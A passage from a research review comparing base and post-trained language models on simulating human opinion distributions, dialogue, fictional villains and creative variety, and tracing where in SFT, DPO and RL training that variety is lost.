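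A simpler possible explanation is that base models are better at continuing a pattern. In later rounds the prompt contains the participant's earlier choices, and a buyer who has trusted the seller nine times will probably do so again. Continuing a pattern is still a way of using evidence about a particular person, so post-trained models would have the same kind of weakness that Sorensen and colleagues found when they gave such models examples of someone's survey answers.

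The base models kept their advantage when Shapira and colleagues asked both models in each pair to predict what a human would do, or to play someone selfish, emotional or naive. The base models won at least 94 percent of comparisons under each of these instructions. When both models received the prompt as plain text, or both in the assistant's chat format, the advantage fell to about 5 to 1.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the relevant knowledge survives in latent form, because a general loss of ability would have hurt the post-trained models in every setting. Their results are evidence against a general loss, but a model that kept its knowledge of textbook games and lost some of what it had learned about retaliation would produce the same prediction scores.

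### Stating a distribution and acting it out

Researchers can get a distribution of opinions from a model in two ways. In emulation, the model answers many times as a member of a group, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of the group would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, argue that earlier studies disagreed about whether models can simulate opinion partly because some measured emulation and others estimation.

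They tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. Each question came in seven conditions: the general public, Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free answers to a question without seeing the options, and another language model matched each answer to an option. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had, for example, just said "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models followed an instruction to answer as a person with that attribute.

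The main measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across four options and a model splits 70, 10, 10 and 10, the distance is 0.30. The averages over the seven conditions were:

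| Model | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in every pair and every condition. The post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs, and the 7B pair was almost tied. Grief-Albert and colleagues had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common. Each post-trained model's answers still shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences with one another as its base model's answers did.

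The base models' emulation was better but still not good, with an average error about the same as the 0.271 that an even split across the four options would have had. They beat the even split for Democrats and the very liberal in all three pairs, but never for Republicans or the very conservative. This is mostly because members of the liberal groups agreed more with one another, which makes an even split a worse guess for them. On the Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors, the base models beat the even split in 20 of 21 cases, so their answers tended to fall near the right part of the scale.

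The instructions may also have put the post-trained models at a disadvantage. The task was to give the response that a person with a given attribute would give, which a model could reasonably interpret as the most typical response. A model that does so will give nearly the same answer all 100 times. Human actors given the same instructions, without knowing one another's answers, might also answer nearly identically.

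### Where people agree and where they don't

The difference between emulation and estimation also affects how to read *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of this kind. It combined 20 sets of human data, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human distribution, and 0 means no improvement on an even split. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94), and post-training lowered the score on the most divided questions.

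The theory of reward training would predict this pattern, since concentrating on one answer is harmless when nearly everyone gives that answer. But the method also contributes to it. Hu and colleagues took the base models' distributions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, so they compared emulation by base models with estimation by assistants. They did this because every post-trained model did worse when they used letter probabilities, and several scored far below zero.

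The other feature is the scoring, which divides each error by the average error of an even split over the whole dataset. A model that always split its probability evenly would score close to 100 on questions that divide people evenly, and badly on those where they agree. Some of the base models were not far from doing this. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.2 overall, against 16.6 for its instruction-tuned version. Part of the base models' advantage on divisive questions may therefore come from spreading probability fairly evenly on any question, rather than from predicting how people disagree.

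Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the benefits of post-training from its drawbacks. In their statistical model, narrower distributions account for a loss of 1.74 points and everything else for a gain of 6.46, which leaves a net gain of 4.72. They think the gain comes mainly from following instructions better. But the method of reading the answers changed along with the training, from emulation to estimation, so some of the 6.46 points could come from that change.

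### What a correct estimate says about latent survival

The post-trained Olmo 3 32B estimated the distribution of a group's opinions with an error of 0.185, but when it answered as members of the group, the distribution of its answers had an error of 0.427. The model still had information about the minority opinions and could express it as numbers. So such a model may retain some information about a minority opinion after post-training, even if it fails to produce that opinion in 100 attempts.

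This is encouraging for latent survival, but the evidence concerns what the model knows about groups, not whether it can speak as a member of one. A pollster may know that 30 percent of Protestants hold a view and still be unable to write a believable letter from one of them. The model might have learned the percentages from published polls rather than from anything Protestants wrote. In the mixture formula, a good estimate suggests that the model has roughly the right weight for each kind of speaker, *p(z | c)*, but provides almost no evidence about how well the model writes as a given speaker, *p(u | c, z)*. A more direct test would assign views to the assistant one at a time, in the proportions it had estimated, and check whether the resulting texts were convincing.

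Grief-Albert and colleagues offer an explanation based on the persona selection model. They suggest that when a post-trained model plays a Republican, it may be simulating the assistant character playing a Republican, and that answers vary less because they all come from that one character. A base model would simulate the Republican directly. They acknowledge that post-training might instead just make outputs less random, with no characters involved, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

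### Groups that are too similar or too different

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the six groups were from one another. The differences were about 70 percent of their human size in the base models' answers and about twice their human size in the post-trained models' answers. The base models also ranked the pairs of groups by closeness more accurately. Their rank correlations with the human data were 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

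The doubling looks like stereotyping, and Grief-Albert and colleagues interpret it that way, but sharpening could also produce it without any new belief about the groups. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree with a statement, a difference of 20 points. If a model squares the odds in each group, the figures become 69 and 31 percent, and the difference grows to 38 points. Sharpening is a less obvious explanation for the poorer rankings, which suggest that the post-trained models are also wrong about some groups.

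Base models may compress the differences between groups simply because they sometimes ignore the stated group. If a base model instead wrote as a random member of the public in 30 percent of its answers, every difference between groups would shrink to 70 percent of its original size.

Some base models respond to group labels less well than this. People with similar levels of education tend to give similar answers, but Suh and colleagues found no such pattern when they prompted the base version of Llama-2-7B with different levels of education. They concluded that labels could not steer the model. It began to follow them only after training on survey data. When an assistant ignores a label, its base model may have ignored it too, so attributing the failure to post-training requires running the same test on the base model.

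A model may respond to labels without predicting individuals any better. Binz and colleagues preceded each transcript with an interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. The effect on prediction ranged from slightly harmful (*d* = −0.02) to slightly helpful (0.02) for both base and instruction-tuned models. It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

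For most tasks, this may be because demographic facts are weak predictors of people's choices, rather than because of a fault in the models. Knowing that someone is 35 and Belgian hardly helps predict which of two buttons they will press. The transcript also contains the person's earlier choices, which are usually better evidence. The developmental experiments are more worrying, because a model that used age properly should have made better predictions in them. But since base models improved no more than assistants did, post-training can't be the cause.

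### Different people or noisy answers?

A hundred varied answers could come from a hundred different people or from one uncertain person answering at random. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) uses two kinds of human experiment that can distinguish these cases.

In the first, people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and later did it again. Their two choices for a word were more similar to each other than to other people's choices, which would not happen if everyone shared the same vague associations. The size of this difference gives a diversity score, which was 15.8 for humans. Each model simulated 150 people and gave colours as numerical codes. No model came near the human score.

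In the second, people answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of an item, which was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models were well below these human figures, and they generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals.

Preference-trained models were on average less diverse than their counterparts without preference training, by 0.5 points on colours and 0.08 on concepts. On colours, this difference is tiny compared with the gap between any model and people, and most of that gap existed before preference training.

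Nearly all of these partners were instruction-tuned models. Murthy and colleagues included one base model, Llama-2-7B, but left it out of the results because it gave so many unusable answers. Their study therefore shows the effect of preference training on models that had already been fine-tuned, and it can't show how much diversity the earlier fine-tuning had removed. In some pairs, the two models had also learned from different examples before preference training, so the difference between them may have more than one cause. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

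Murthy and colleagues tried three ways of creating simulated people. They described a person by race, gender, home town, age and job, put an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia before the question, or scrambled the words of such a sentence. The irrelevant and scrambled text increased diversity more than the descriptions did, so a researcher who measured only the spread of answers could mistake this effect for a richer set of characters. Comparing voices in dialogue and fiction is a useful check, because a reader can judge whether a speaker is coherent.

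### The models that outsiders can test

The paired comparisons require both the base and post-trained versions of a model. The companies with the strongest assistants don't release the base models behind them, so independent researchers work with open families such as Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Olmo. The best predictor of human responses in Psych-201 was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, partly because newer Qwen generations have no public base model of that size.

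Grief-Albert and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model, only on estimation, where its error of 0.142 was the lowest in their study. Without access to its base model, nobody outside Anthropic can determine how much of that accuracy came from post-training, or how much better the base model would have been at emulation.

Trends among open models suggest that the gap would not disappear with scale. Shapira and colleagues found that base models' median advantage in correlation in the bargaining game rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. But frontier models differ from these in training data and methods as well as size. A company could settle the question for its own models by running Psych-201 on versions saved before and after post-training.

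## Voices and characters in dialogue and fiction

A poll records which option people chose, but not how they would have worded their answers. A model could match every percentage in a survey and still write every respondent in the same voice. The length of a speaker's replies, their spelling, their mood and what they leave unsaid do much to make a character recognizable, and multiple-choice questions measure none of these. To study voices, researchers have had models write the next line of real conversations, play customers and villains, and compose poems and metaphors.

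### Writing someone's next reply

Kang and colleagues took conversations from five collections. One contains Reddit threads, and two (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat) contain people's chats with AI assistants. In the other two, one person helps another find restaurants and sights in Cambridge (MultiWOZ) or plan an outing (DialOp). The researchers cut each conversation off just before someone's turn and had seven pairs of base and post-trained models write that turn eight times. The base models received only the transcript, ending with the next speaker's label, while the post-trained models received the transcript with an instruction to continue as the user.

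They then measured how well each model predicted what the person really wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was about as unsure of each token as if it had to pick from 13 equally likely ones. These are the Reddit results for the six pairs with full figures:

| Model | Perplexity of human replies: base | Post-trained | MAUVE: base | Post-trained | Distinct replies out of 8: base | Post-trained |
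|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 36.8 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 129.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

The base model had the lower perplexity on human replies in all six pairs and all five collections. On Reddit, the gap ranged from 25 percent for Mistral to a factor of nine for Qwen3-8B. The post-trained Qwen3 models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may assign a low probability to any immediate reply, whatever its voice, and their figures may overstate the loss. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported a typical perplexity increase of 50 to 100 percent on Reddit text in *Identity, Cooperation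 and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*.

MAUVE compares whole sets of replies. It turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, groups similar replies into clusters, and compares how often the human and simulated replies fall into each cluster. A model scores lower if it leaves out kinds of reply that people write or produces kinds that they don't. A score of 1 means that the two sets are indistinguishable. Base models scored higher than their post-trained counterparts in 28 of the 30 combinations of model pair and collection. The exceptions were the two Qwen2.5 pairs on MultiWOZ, where the post-trained models scored slightly higher. Base models also scored much lower on MultiWOZ (0.62 to 0.71) and DialOp (0.46 to 0.64) than on Reddit. In both of those collections the speaker has a list of goals to pursue, although the smaller samples may account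 for some of the drop.

Post-training changed the function of the replies less consistently. Kang and colleagues used a classifier to label each MultiWOZ turn by its function, such as requesting, informing or thanking, and compared sequences of three turns with those in the human dialogues. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the base models were 0.33 to 0.35 away from people and the post-trained models were 0.31 to 0.41 away. Both post-trained Qwen2.5 models were closer to people than their base models were. So post-training seems to change how a simulated customer talks more reliably than what the customer is trying to do.

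The DialOp conversations show how a post-trained model can fail to sound like a person. In one, a speaker had a private list of wishes for an outing, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model just said they were fine. The post-trained model also asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating, which few people would do in reply to a greeting. An annotating model counted 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per reply from the post-trained models, 0.9 to 1.2 from the base models and 0.9 from people. The count for the post-trained models is somewhat inflated because they repeated the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to spot.

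The last two columns of the table estimate how many of the eight replies differed in meaning. Post-training reduced this number in every pair and every collection. But each conversation has only one real next reply, so nobody knows how varied eight people's replies would have been, and there is some sign that base models are too varied. A model that matched human text exactly would have the same perplexity on human replies as on its own. On Reddit, the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 32.2 on people's replies and 2.8 on its own. Every base model had a higher perplexity on its own replies than on people's, by up to two and a half times, both on Reddit and in the two collections of assistant chats. Part of the base models' variety is therefore probably rambling.

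### Which people go missing

Moon and colleagues argue that instruction tuning selectively weakens or removes negative human traits, and so leaves out the people who have them, who may well be the majority. They call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average.

Moon and colleagues' idea is plausible, but their evidence for it is thin. They rely on a 2025 study by Li and others, which found that instruction-tuned models used few words about hardship, social difficulty or bad experiences when describing people. This is evidence only of narrowing in what models write by default. In their own experiments, Moon and colleagues gave base models long first-person life stories, then asked them to divide money with members of either political party. In one experiment, real Republicans gave $0.65 more to a fellow Republican than to a Democrat, and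 those simulated by Qwen2.5-72B gave $0.73 more. So a base model can reproduce an unflattering partisan bias, but we can't tell whether post-training would have removed it, because the experiment didn't include a post-trained model.

Developers often test customer-service agents on simulated customers, and comparing these with real customers is more informative about who is missing. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found politeness markers, such as "please" and "thank you", in 39.2 percent of simulated customers' turns and 19.9 percent of real ones'. When service fails, real customers are direct, emotional and often confrontational, while simulated ones stay polite and hedge, a pattern that *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) calls a "Utopian Tendency". Terse people are also underrepresented. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29.0 percent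 of human turns were short, compared with 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's. These studies compare simulated customers with people rather than with base models, so they show who is missing but not whether post-training removed them.

Many of the characters missing from models' simulations are ordinary people. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) used a model to classify 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and found that 22.6 percent contained user behaviour that makes an assistant's job harder. The most common problem was leaving out necessary information, followed by giving too much information and then by making up details. Hostility was one of the categories but not among the top three. A simulated customer who volunteers every detail therefore fails to represent the typical difficult user, who is vague rather than hostile.

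*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) checks simulations against real purchases and finds that the simulated customers don't lose interest in the cases where the real ones did. Making every simulated customer a little ruder would not fix this, because a developer could match the average level of politeness and still get those particular customers wrong.

Kang and colleagues say that both base and post-trained models have difficulty simulating confused people. Neither can easily "unknow" facts that a described person wouldn't know, or attempt a problem by a realistic wrong method. Base models reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them. Kang and colleagues give no figures for this, but their account fits what Binz and colleagues found in psychology experiments, where predictions of how people reason were among those that post-training worsened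 most.

### Egoists and villains

If post-training suppresses unpleasant people, assistants should also have trouble playing them in fiction. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. The models received a character profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then looked for lapses in character and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

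$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *Dₘ* the largest of them and *T* the number of turns the character spoke. The last term compensates for the extra chances to slip in a longer scene.

| Moral level | Share of characters in the source stories | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
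| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The largest drop in scores comes at the egoists, who put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm. Villains scored only slightly lower. Egoists are more common in these stories than paragons and still scored half a point lower, which suggests that models don't play bad characters poorly just because fiction contains few of them. By the formula, a fall of 0.43 is a little less than one extra minor lapse per scene, a modest difference in practice.

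Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because traits that conflict with honesty and helpfulness were among the hardest for models to play. The average penalties for hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains were all above 3.5. In their example, a scheming fairy queen tries to seduce her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a match of shouting, insults and shoving, a cruder kind of villainy than the character's profile described.

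Some of their numbers don't fit this explanation. Loyal villains had an even higher penalty, 3.74, and loyal paragons (3.43) did worse than cruel villains (3.33). Loyalty and deceit may both be hard because an actor has to sustain them through a scene, whereas a single line can convey cruelty. The rankings also don't clearly follow safety training. The Claude models did worse at villains than their general reputation would suggest, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which are not especially known for caution, had the lowest scores.

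The bigger limitation is that Yi and colleagues tested only post-trained models. A base model might play egoists just as badly, or play characters at all four levels worse. Testing this would require writing the scenes as scripts for base models to continue. The existing test is good evidence that assistants play selfish characters less convincingly than kind ones, but only suggestive evidence that post-training is the reason.

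### Originality and the sameness of ideas

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions gave 7 far too often, and their answers were roughly ten times further from an even distribution than the base model's. In sequences of ten numbers, the post-trained versions tended to avoid repeats, while the base model repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance.

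This is a real drop in randomness, but it is weak evidence that the model has become less humanlike, because people also favour 7 and avoid repeats. A post-trained model that answers 7 believably imitates one person, but it imitates a crowd poorly because many people in a crowd would pick other numbers.

The same predictability makes the models easier to beat in games. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and pick the best reply. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 percentage points more rounds than it won, and Meta's own post-trained version lost 50 points more. The post-trained versions became more predictable after a win or a tie, as people also do.

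Their poetry contest bears more directly on voice. Three of the 70-billion-parameter models, one base and two post-trained, each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics (coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones). People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant. It wrote the most preferred poem on one topic, but its poems had the worst median rank for preference, about tenth out of 15. Preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The contest was small and decided by each model's best poem, but it suggests how training on people's preferences could favour one agreeable style even if nobody wanted fewer styles.

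In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of sameness, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of answers on a scale where unrelated answers get 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones get 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page word for word. They didn't compare base models with their post-trained versions, and they leave open whether the sameness comes from pretraining or from later training.

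Researchers also dispute how much sameness there is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be fairly similar. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20 to 32 percent also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested.

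Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured how varied human answers would be. In the original study's data, 90 percent of metaphors for time mention a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up on them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

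In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) provide the missing evidence from base models, at least for metaphors. They had three base models complete the phrase "time is". After a plain introduction, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same introduction, the model chose a river in 87 percent of cases. Olmo 3 chose a thief in 85 percent of cases, and Qwen3 did so in 76 percent.

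So a few words in an assistant's style can produce much of the sameness without any post-training. In the mixture formula, the greeting raises the probability of a kind of speaker who uses familiar metaphors. This supports the view that post-training mostly selects a character that was already there. But three well-worn metaphors in the prompt also made the answers converge, so the effect isn't specific to assistants. Base models' pretraining data may also have included plenty of assistant-written text, and Fortier and colleagues suspect this is true of Qwen3 in particular.

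### Playing a role and covering a population

Anyone who needs one convincing character for an hour of conversation will probably do better with an assistant than with a base model, because an assistant accepts a description of the character and keeps to the subject. Even Moon and colleagues, who advocate base models, used an instruction-tuned model to discard base-model output that contained computer code, web markup or factual inconsistencies, or that wasn't dialogue.

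Kang and colleagues' experiment also favors base models because a model wrote only one turn at a time, always after a real conversation, so its earlier mistakes couldn't affect later turns. A base model that drifts a little with every reply could do very well on this test and still be unusable after 20 turns. The post-trained models received a brief generic instruction for each collection, and better instructions might have helped them. *Lost in Simulation* reports that telling simulated customers to be less polite made them better stand-ins for some of the groups they had represented worst.

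The objection is right about skill at playing a named role, but to represent the range of real people, a model must also produce the right mix of characters when nobody has specified them. Suppose a fifth of a shop's customers are impatient. If a model plays an impatient customer only on request, its simulated customers will otherwise leave out that fifth, even if it plays the role perfectly when asked.

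The shop can fix this by requesting impatience in a fifth of the simulations. That works because somebody has noticed and counted the impatient customers. It can't add kinds of people that nobody has thought to list, and it may not produce enough variety among customers who share a label. A hundred requests for an impatient customer could produce the same customer a hundred times, much as post-trained models gave nearly uniform answers when they played members of a political group.

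Tests that judge one reply at a time can easily miss this. Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test by Jones and Bergen (2025) in which judges compared a person with a GPT model and took the model for the human 70 percent of the time. The figure would have been 50 percent if the two had been indistinguishable, so the judges could evidently tell them apart but usually mislabelled them. The best strategy for fooling a judge is to give the most typically human reply every time, whereas real people are often untypical. A model can therefore be judged human more often than real people are, while representing very few of them.

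## Where in post-training variety is lost, and how much of the loss is removal of bad answers

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which training step reduced variety, and early studies pointed to different steps. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), trained models to summarize text and found that RLHF made the summaries less varied than SFT did, in both wording and meaning. Summaries of different texts also became more alike, as we would expect if the model used the same style for every subject. A 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured variety after each step of the usual pipeline and traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Other studies attributed sameness in stories to DPO and sameness in reasoning to SFT.

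Karouzos and colleagues point out that none of this work separated the training method from the data. They therefore compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics and code to stories and contested topics. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers removed any written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

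### Different words for the same idea

Their lexical measure counts the different word sequences in the 16 answers, up to five tokens long, and compares the count with what chance would produce in text of that length. Their semantic measure, like MAUVE, represents the content of each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If *eᵢ* is the embedding of answer *i*, scaled to length 1, the semantic variety of *K* answers is

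$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine is 1 for two answers with the same embedding and about 0 for unrelated ones, so *D* is 0 for 16 copies of one answer and close to 1 for 16 unrelated answers. A related score converts the same embeddings into an effective number of different answers, so 16 answers split evenly between two unrelated ideas score 2.

Lexical and semantic variety can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, the finished Think model told more similar stories than the base model but used more varied words. Its semantic score was 0.20, against 0.54 for the base model, while its lexical score was 0.80, against 0.23. The base model's low lexical score probably reflects repeated phrases, which base models often produce at low temperatures like the 0.6 used here.

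*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports how well measures of variety agree with human labels. It uses a benchmark for which a crowd worker wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. A good measure should score the different continuations as more varied than the paraphrases. On one part of the benchmark, a measure based on sentence embeddings distinguished the two kinds of set with 85 percent accuracy, while counting distinct word sequences was 51 percent accurate, about the same as guessing.

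This is a good reason to prefer semantic measures for comparing ideas, but it also shows why they are weaker for comparing voices. If a clergyman, a teenager and a lawyer all decline the same invitation, their replies mean the same thing in different voices, and the benchmark would count them as paraphrases with little variety. A measure that does well on the benchmark may therefore miss much of what distinguishes one character from another. Stories can also become alike in ways that neither kind of measure is designed to detect. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found narrowing in how stories open and in how their emotional tone rises and falls, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

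### Three routes from one base model

The Think and Instruct lines both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but they learn from different data, and the Instruct line answers without written reasoning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. The table gives the change in semantic variety at each step, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

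| Line and task | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, contested topics (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, contested topics (PRISM) | none | none | −5 | 95% |
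| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero, stories | none | none | 0 | 100% |

On average, Think and Instruct lose about the same amount of variety, but nearly all of Think's loss occurs in SFT, while a large part of Instruct's occurs in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues emphasize this contrast, but it mostly disappears on PRISM and on stories, the tasks closest to opinions and voices, where SFT causes most of the loss in both models.

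PRISM contains prompts that people wrote for a study of how views about AI answers differ between people and cultures. Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety on these prompts, one of the largest falls on any task, and the effective number of different answers dropped from 4.6 to 1.6. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether the answers contradicted one another. Scores above 1 mean more contradiction than agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Although Think's answers were much more similar in content than the base model's, they still sometimes contradicted one another. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects several points of view or a single confused one.

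A language model used as a judge preferred stories from both finished assistants to the base model's in 97 percent of comparisons. The loss of variety therefore came with a large gain in quality, at least as measured by that judge's preferences.

The RL-Zero result is the most encouraging in the study, especially because the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty to keep the models close to the base model. But most of these models had changed little, so they would be expected to keep their variety. They solved 50 to 61 percent of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, close to the base model's rate and far below Think's, and their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. The variant trained on general rewards did become clearly better at everyday instructions, where the judge preferred it to the base model in 77 percent of comparisons, but it lost about half its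 variety on those prompts.

One of the variants trained on code is a better test. Its success rate on a set of programming problems rose from 1.6 to 66.5 percent, though some of that gain probably came from learning the required format. It kept 97 percent of the base model's variety on PRISM and nearly all of it on stories. So reinforcement learning on a narrow skill can leave the variety of answers on unrelated subjects largely intact, which fits the earlier finding that it erases fewer old skills than SFT does. Longer training might still reduce that variety. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that on reasoning problems, training keeps narrowing a model's range of solutions after its accuracy on single attempts has mostly stopped improving.

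Khoriaty and colleagues found a similar sequence in the previous generation, Olmo 2, with a different measure. They fed ten answers to a prompt, one after another, into a separate base model. If the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. They multiplied the last answer's remaining unpredictability by a measure of how plausible each answer is on its own, so that gibberish doesn't count as variety. On everyday instructions, the score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after SFT, 0.29 after DPO and 0.28 after RLVR. About three quarters of the fall came at SFT. But they scored at most the first 100 tokens of each answer, so an assistant's stock opening phrases may account for some of the fall.

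### What the training data explain

The average figures for Think and Instruct are evidence that the training method alone doesn't determine where variety is lost. Both lines used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order, but after SFT one had 38 percent of the base model's variety and the other had 62 percent. Reinforcement learning slightly raised variety in Think and lowered it in Instruct.

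Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in Think's variety to its SFT answers, which came mainly from two related models. Instruct's SFT examples came from more sources, including three GPT models. SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so similar examples should produce similar answers.

Instruct's results also show that SFT can increase variety. Its SFT started from the Think model that had already gone through SFT, so the table's −38 is the result of two rounds. The first removed 62 percent of the base model's variety, and the second restored 24 points. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds more generally that SFT can bring a model's variety closer to that of the target data, from above or below. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that SFT biases models towards the limited variety of their fine-tuning data, and that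 the problem gets worse as models grow.

Variety recovered very unevenly across tasks in Instruct. The second round restored 89 percent of the variety that the first had removed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions, but only 13 percent on PRISM and 12 percent on stories. Broader data thus did little for the tasks where voices matter most, although several other tasks, including writing code, recovered about as little or less. Voices may have recovered so little because the new examples still came largely from assistants, which may solve a problem in different ways but still write like the same sort of person.

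It is also unclear whether retraining brought back variety that had survived in the model or taught the model new variety from the new examples. Measuring the answers can't distinguish these possibilities, so the restored variety alone doesn't show that the original variety survived.

The study also does not isolate the number of sources as the cause, because the Instruct data included examples of software tool calls and left out written reasoning, and no model was trained on the Instruct data directly from the base model. Instruct may have lost more variety in DPO simply because Think had little left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data affect when and how sharply variety falls more than how much remains at the end. That is a reasonable reading of these two model lines, but two lines from one developer are too few to establish a general minimum.

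### Turning off the reasoning and the chat format

To check whether Think's written reasoning made its answers more alike, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer immediately. They report that this restored no variety, and the effect was small on most tasks. The semantic score rose from 0.09 to 0.10 on PRISM, where the base model scored 0.41, and from 0.20 to 0.25 on stories, where the base model scored 0.54.

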